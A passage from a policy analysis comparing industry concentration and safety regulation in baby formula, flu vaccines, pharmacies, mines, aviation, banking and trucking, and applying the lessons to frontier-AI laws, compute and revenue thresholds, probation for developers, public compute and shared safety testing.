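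Congress later required manufacturers to warn the FDA of production interruptions and to plan for them. The market is still concentrated, so another long closure could cause another shortage. Some newcomers have entered, including ByHeart, a startup that began selling formula in 2022. It recalled all of its products in November 2025 after a botulism outbreak linked to its formula put about 50 babies in hospital. The FDA had sent it a warning letter in 2023 about conditions at one of its plants. ByHeart had only about 1% of the market, so parents could switch to other brands and there was no general shortage.

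The American flu vaccine market was even more concentrated in 2004. Two companies, Aventis Pasteur and Chiron, expected to make nearly all of the roughly 100 million doses for that winter. Chiron made its share, almost half, at a single factory in Liverpool. FDA inspectors had found contamination problems there in 2003 but left the company to correct them voluntarily. On 5 October 2004 the British regulator suspended the factory's licence because bacteria had contaminated some of the vaccine.

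The contaminated doses never reached patients, so the harm came from the resulting shortage. American health officials asked healthy adults to go without so that old and sick people could have the remaining doses. It is unclear how many people caught flu as a result.

The FDA then made entry easier by approving new suppliers' vaccines on evidence of an immune response and letting the companies confirm later that the vaccines prevented illness. GlaxoSmithKline entered in 2005, and by the winter of 2007 five companies supplied the market. No shortage on that scale has happened since.

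### Hidden firms and widespread failures

| Case | Number of firms | Who inspected | Harm | Reform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding pharmacies | About 3,000 making sterile drugs | State boards, with unclear federal powers | 64 deaths | Federal standards for bulk compounders | Mostly successful |
| Chinese coal mines | Tens of thousands | Mainly local officials | 7,000 deaths in 2002 | Closures, mergers and stricter supervision | Far fewer deaths, some still concealed |
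| Boeing 737 MAX | Two worldwide | FAA and Boeing's own engineers | 346 deaths | More FAA control of those engineers | Partly successful |
| Baby formula | Four with about 90% of sales | FDA | National shortage | Emergency imports, warnings of interruptions | Market still concentrated |
| Flu vaccine | Two main suppliers | FDA and British regulator | Nearly half of doses lost | Faster approval of new suppliers | Successful |

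A bad firm can hide more easily among thousands of others. If a state inspects a tenth of its pharmacies each year, a dangerous one can operate for a decade without a visit. Regulators already knew about Boeing and Abbott and had warnings about both, but they had difficulty judging what they saw and acting on it.

Concentration makes each failure larger. Suppose every supplier has a 5% chance of having to stop production in a given year, and the suppliers fail independently. On average, the country loses 5% of its supply whether it has two equal suppliers or ten. But the chance of losing at least half of the supply at once is almost 10% with two suppliers and below 0.01% with ten. Ten suppliers are much safer if stocks can cover a small loss but a large one leaves babies without food.

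This argument applies to AI when customers depend on a service. If half of a country's hospitals used one company's model and the company had to withdraw it, the result would resemble the formula shortage. The argument doesn't apply when a single release can hurt everyone, because criminals need only one dangerous open-weight model and its developer's market share makes little difference. In that case, as with reckless releases, more developers mean more risk.

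Regulators also find it harder to punish a supplier that people can't replace. Closing Abbott's factory caused a national crisis, whereas parents had little trouble when ByHeart closed, so the FDA had to press Abbott for a safe reopening as well as for better hygiene. A government that wanted to suspend a leading AI developer's model would face the same problem if thousands of businesses had built on it. A few more capable suppliers, even ones slightly behind the frontier, would make the threat of suspension more believable.

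### Differences that may come from regulation

Part of the contrast may have little to do with the number of firms. The best evidence comes from China. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that death rates rose when the central government handed control of mines to the provinces, and rose more where the officials in charge had local roots. They argue that such officials could collude more easily with mine owners. The 2011 working paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie 2011), dates the period of provincial control to 1998–2000. The government was already closing small mines in those years, so growth in the number of firms is unlikely to explain the rise in deaths.

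Boeing and Airbus had been the only two large aircraft manufacturers since 1997, and American airlines had no passenger deaths in crashes from 2010 to 2017, so a market with two manufacturers can produce very safe aircraft. Boeing's hurry to match Airbus and the change in who supervised its checking engineers probably explain more of the MAX failure than concentration does. Good supervision can also keep an industry of many firms safe, as in American nuclear power and in aviation after 1978.

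Better regulation would probably have prevented the NECC outbreak too, since both the state and the FDA knew about the pharmacy. But the quality of regulation is hard to separate from the number of firms here. The state and the FDA failed to follow up partly because there were so many pharmacies, and the division of work between state boards and the FDA suited an industry of small local firms.

Earlier inspections might have prevented the contamination at Abbott and Chiron, but concentration explains why a problem at one factory caused shortages across a country. The number of firms seems to mainly affect how far a failure spreads, while regulation seems to mainly affect how likely a failure is.

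Regulation also affected the number of firms. Tariffs and FDA labelling and testing rules kept most foreign baby formula out of the United States. The federal food programme for poor mothers, which buys about half of the country's formula, gives one company an exclusive contract in each state. Two other flu vaccine makers, Parkedale and Wyeth, left the market between 2000 and 2002 after trouble meeting the FDA's manufacturing standards, and Wyeth also had millions of unsold doses. When the FDA later sped up approval, it still inspected the new suppliers' factories, which reduced the delay to entry while keeping a safeguard for patients.

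## Thresholds, exemptions and probation for new firms

Safety rules helped keep new suppliers out of the American baby formula market, while a gap in drug safety rules let one small pharmacy harm hundreds of patients. Legislators writing AI laws try to avoid both outcomes by setting thresholds, so that the heavier duties apply only to large firms or to models trained with a great deal of computation.

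### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and keep staff ready to report incidents, and that this costs $2 million a year whatever the firm's size. That is 0.4% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $500 million, 4% at $50 million and 20% at $10 million. Few companies have a profit margin as high as 20%, so the smallest firm would have to find new investors, raise its prices or give up.

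Accounting rules have also cost smaller companies more relative to their revenue. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American listed companies pay auditors to check their internal financial controls. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that median audit fees were $1.14 per $100 of revenue at companies worth up to $75 million that had adopted the new checks, compared with $0.13 at companies worth more than $1 billion.

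Most published estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules concern applications, and estimates for the laws on frontier models are scarce. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, looked at "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. It put the cost of setting up the required quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's AI Act, estimated costs of up to €400,000 for a firm with a turnover of €10 million. CEPS objected that many firms already had quality management systems and would not pay for them twice.

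Revenue is a poor yardstick for startups aiming at the frontier, because they are funded by investors. A compliance cost of $2 million is less than 0.2% of the $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop has raised. Costs of this size will not keep such startups away from the frontier.

Compliance costs weigh more on firms some way behind the frontier. Based on Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in mid-2025 and would cost less than $6 million now. In Cournot's formula, adding $2 million to a fixed cost of $10 million reduces the number of such firms a market can support from ten to nine. Adding the same amount to a fixed cost of $1 billion has almost no effect on the number of firms.

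Waiting for approval can cost a startup more than the paperwork does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If approval took three months, a startup that spends $5 million a month would spend $15 million before its first sale, while an established lab could keep selling its previous model.

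### Whom the laws cover

California and New York passed frontier-AI laws in late 2025, and KPMG (2026) reports that Illinois followed in mid-2026. All three cover developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. California's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and Illinois also requires independent audits of large developers.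 California's legislators dropped a plan for such audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the White House has argued that a patchwork of state rules is especially hard on startups. The argument is weak for these three laws because they are so similar. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If they do, complying with all three laws would cost little more than complying with one.

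The EU's AI Act has no revenue test. The developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below that threshold, for example because of the model's abilities or number of users.

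The EU's relief for small firms does little for such a developer. Firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover get free priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where they can test products under an authority's supervision. They also get simpler paperwork, lower fees and lower maximum fines. But most of this relief concerns AI applications. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine is €300,000, or 3% of turnover, for breaking the rules on high-risk uses, but €15 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

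In the United States, two federal proposals from this summer set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but use different measures of a firm's size. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would exempt firms with revenue of $50 million or less from its frontier rules. It would define large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, adds a test based on how much a firm spends on AI development. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

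| Law or proposal | Training computation | Size test | Duties above the size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, presumed systemic risk | None | None extra |
| California | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Published risk framework |
| New York | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Published risk framework, filings on ownership |
| Illinois | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | As New York, plus independent audits |
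| Great American AI Act, June draft | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million for any duty, over $500 million for the full set | Published framework, assessment by a licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI in 36 months | Published framework, annual audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, July version, very large developers | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI in 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

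The July figures may change. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues count it among three serious bills before Congress, along with MONITOR and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would have government evaluators work inside AI companies.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

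In October a fourth text, a bill drafted by Anthropic, began to circulate in Congress. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected that it would treat every model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said parts of the bill might be sensible if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but argued that its wording would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

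Sacks returned to the point on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the compute used for leading models, roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. He argues that smaller labs could not absorb the cost of the rules as rich labs could, and he has long suspected that the rules are meant to have this effect. Fortune (2026) reports that he accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily obey.

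Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier. It did in 2023, when Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A $2 million duty would now add a third or more to the price of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

The number of startups the bill would burden depends on its other conditions. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes periodic assessments by independent evaluators, whom the lab may pay. To stop a release, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model might cause at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The article mentions no revenue or spending test, but if the bill has one like the FRONTIER Act's, most of Sacks's startups would be exempt.

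Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Sacks on the number. Its spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", and when Sacks made a similar accusation earlier, co-founder Jack Clark called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder. LawAI, a legal research institute, offers a better defence of a low threshold. It warned California that better algorithms, distillation and more computing at the time of use could all make models below a threshold dangerous enough to regulate.

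If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations today matches one that took about 9 × 10²⁵ two years ago. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 falls below both the European and the American thresholds. Its successor, released three months later, outscored Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, although Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times as much computation as the EU's threshold.

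A low threshold therefore covers many ordinary models and can still miss a capable one. SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its critics feared that a fixed number would eventually cover routine work while missing efficient, dangerous models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Regular revision would help, but the FRONTIER Act's July version let officials only raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Raising them would spare small firms as computing gets cheaper, but officials could not lower them if a small model turned out to be dangerous.

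### A rich lab with nothing to sell

Tax and accounting records show a firm's revenue, and a firm with large sales can usually afford to comply with the rules and reaches many people. But a revenue test can miss a lab that builds a dangerous model before it sells anything. Such a lab could raise $3 billion, as Safe Superintelligence had by April 2025, train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and use it only inside the company to speed up its own research.

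Under the three state laws, this lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. It would not have to publish a framework, which is where a developer must explain how it protects its model's parameters from theft. It would not have to publish a transparency report either, because it has released nothing. Its main remaining duty would be to report serious incidents. Under the June federal draft, a lab with no revenue would have no frontier duties.

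This lab would soon have spent $1 billion, but it would still fall outside the FRONTIER Act's middle tier because the July version also required revenue above $50 million. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. The test would spare them just as well if the bill required either $1 billion of spending or high revenue, since a lab that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford $2 million for a safety plan.

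Penalties have the same gap. In June Anthropic proposed fines tied to a company's global annual revenue, Quartz reports. A company with no revenue would owe nothing, so a law of that kind needs a minimum fine or one based on spending.

No size threshold would cover a few engineers who strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, because they use very little computation and may have no revenue. The original developer's decision to publish the model therefore matters more than where the threshold is set.

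### New banks on probation

Probationary oversight means supervising a new firm more closely for a set period after it enters the market. Unlike an exemption, it subjects the newcomer to stricter rules than its established rivals.

For decades, American bank regulators have put new banks on probation. A new bank supervised by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, must keep capital of at least 8% of its assets, while an established bank needs 5% to count as well capitalised. Examiners visit a new bank in its first months and every year after that, and it needs the FDIC's approval for any major change to its business plan.

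Probation for new banks lasted three years until August 2009, when the FDIC extended it to seven. Young banks made up an outsized share of the failures of 2008 and 2009, and most of them failed between their fourth and seventh years. This fits Robert DeYoung's finding that new banks start out safer than others and become riskier once their founding capital runs down. The FDIC had been relaxing its supervision just as the risk grew. It also found that many troubled young banks had grown too fast or departed from the plans it had approved.

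In April 2016 the FDIC cut probation for new banks back to three years, partly to encourage more to open. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that openings had dropped from about 100 a year to about one. They estimated that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without any new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Longer probation could have caused only part of the remaining decline, and openings stayed far below their old level after 2016.

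A rough calculation may explain why the effect was modest. A new bank with $200 million in assets must hold $6 million more capital at 8% than at 5%. If shareholders expect 10% a year and depositors accept 2%, that capital costs $480,000 a year more than deposits would, so four more years of probation cost about $1.9 million. That is a nuisance for a bank of this size, but probably not enough to stop its founders from opening it.

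It is unknown whether the longer probation period prevented failures, because so few banks opened while it applied. Banks founded under the three-year version between 2000 and 2008 often failed, which counts against it, though they might have done worse without it.

### Safety audits of new trucking firms

Congress ordered safety reviews of new trucking companies in 1999, and in 2003 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration began monitoring every new interstate carrier for its first 18 months. An auditor checks whether the company tests its drivers for drugs, employs only licensed drivers, limits their hours and maintains its trucks. Congress later shortened the deadline for the audit to 12 months, and to 120 days for bus companies.

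The early audits were mainly educational, and a carrier could pass despite serious faults. Since December 2009 a carrier has failed automatically if it breaks any one of 16 basic rules, and it loses its registration if it doesn't fix the problem in time. In 2003 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carriers prove their fitness before they start driving, since a new carrier can cause a fatal crash long before its audit.

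There is no good estimate of how many crashes the audits have prevented, because every new carrier goes through the programme and researchers have no similar group without audits to compare. In 2012 GAO looked for "chameleon" carriers, which close after a bad safety record and reopen under a new name. Among applicants that showed signs of this, 18% were later involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. The regulator was then vetting only bus and household-moving companies for such histories, so other carriers with bad records could reopen and be treated as new firms.

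### Probation for an AI developer

Copying these probation schemes unchanged would be a mistake, because a developer's age explains very little of its safety rating. Probation would fit better if it began when any developer, old or new, first reached a dangerous level of capability, and ended once the developer had released perhaps two generations of models without a serious unresolved finding. A probation of fixed length could end just before the developer built its first dangerous model.

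During that time, the developer might have to admit outside testers before each release and seek approval for major changes of plan. A product company starting to train frontier models, or a lab deciding to publish a model's parameters, would be comparable to a bank departing from its business plan. The developer could also carry insurance, which would serve the same purpose as a bank's extra capital.

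Britain lets a new bank open with a restricted licence for up to a year, holding no more than £50,000 in total deposits while it finishes building its systems. An AI developer could similarly offer a new model to a limited number of customers first. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, which anyone can copy as soon as it is released.

Probation would take up testers' time, which is already short, and delay the newcomer's first sales. It could also be undermined by the chameleon problem, in which the founders of a lab under supervision leave and start another with much of the same knowledge. A regulator would have to track the people and the models as well as the company's name.

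### Public computing power with conditions

Governments already give startups computing time, and they could attach safety conditions to it. California plans to build a computing cluster, CalCompute, for both AI research and safety testing.

A firm has reason to accept safety conditions in exchange for free chip time when the time is worth more than the conditions cost. At $2 per chip an hour, a year on all of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is worth about $95 million. A tenth of that, $9.5 million, would cover much of one training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. A startup that got it free would still be $7.5 million better off after paying $2 million for outside tests and better security. The same offer is worth less than 1% of the capital of a lab with $1.2 billion, so that lab would refuse any condition it disliked. Conditional offers of chip time can therefore influence fast followers but have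 little effect on new frontier labs.

The most valuable condition would probably be a test for dangerous capabilities before the startup publishes its model's parameters, because it can't take them back. The operator of the public machine should also grant chip time in instalments and test the model between them, because a startup that has finished training no longer needs the machine.

Taxpayers would pay for the chip time and for the staff who check the conditions. Because firms choose whether to apply, the programme would support careful startups without restraining careless ones that have private money. A firm that joined could also move its other work to the free chips and use its own for riskier work.

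### Shared testing services

Small firms could also share the cost of tests. Suppose a good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons costs $3 million to build and $100,000 to run on one model. Ten firms that each built and ran their own would spend $31 million in total. If a public body built one test and ran it for all ten, the total would be $4 million, or $400,000 a firm.

American workplace regulators offer a similar service. Small businesses can ask for a free safety visit from consultants who work separately from the inspectors and don't issue fines. In return, the business must agree to correct any serious hazards. The same arrangement for AI would encourage startups to show testers their problems early.

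Staff are the main constraint. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that governments can hire enough experts, and also distrusts private testers who work like credit rating agencies. He would prefer a body like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s. Like the rating agencies, Underwriters Laboratories is paid by the companies whose products it assesses, but it was originally financed by fire insurers, who lost money when a bad product passed. AI has no comparable group of insurers yet.

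Demand from the largest companies could make the shortage worse. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and small firms will be competing for the same auditors.

Once firms know what a shared test contains, they can train their models to pass it. A shared test can also miss the same danger in every firm's models. The testing body would have to keep part of the test secret and replace it often.

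### Duties triggered by capability

Legislators could base duties on what a model can do instead of using size tests. A startup would then have almost no duties unless its model could help an attacker, in which case it would have the full set, however small it was. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists benchmark results among the possible ways to decide which models need regulating, along with revenue, number of users and size.

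Compute is a popular threshold because a developer knows the figure before training ends, whereas capability has to be measured. A rule can use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones face the full duty. Suppose 100 models lie above 10²⁵ FLOP and ten of them are dangerous. Imposing a $2 million duty on all 100 costs $200 million, while screening them all at $100,000 each costs $10 million. If the test catches nine of the dangerous models and wrongly flags five harmless ones, 14 developers pay the full $2 million and the total comes to $38 million, but one dangerous model escapes the duty. This approach would meet most of Sacks's objection to 10²⁵, since an ordinary startup would pay only for one test.

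The screening test has to be good, and nobody can currently promise that. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules covered preemption of state law in far more detail than measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. Anthropic has admitted that its own tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Developers would also have a reason not to test too thoroughly, because a bad result would cost them money. Somebody else would therefore have to run the test.

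Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP would still not be covered. Testers can partly close this gap for open-weight models by downloading and examining them without the developer's cooperation, as AISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but by then everyone else can download them too.
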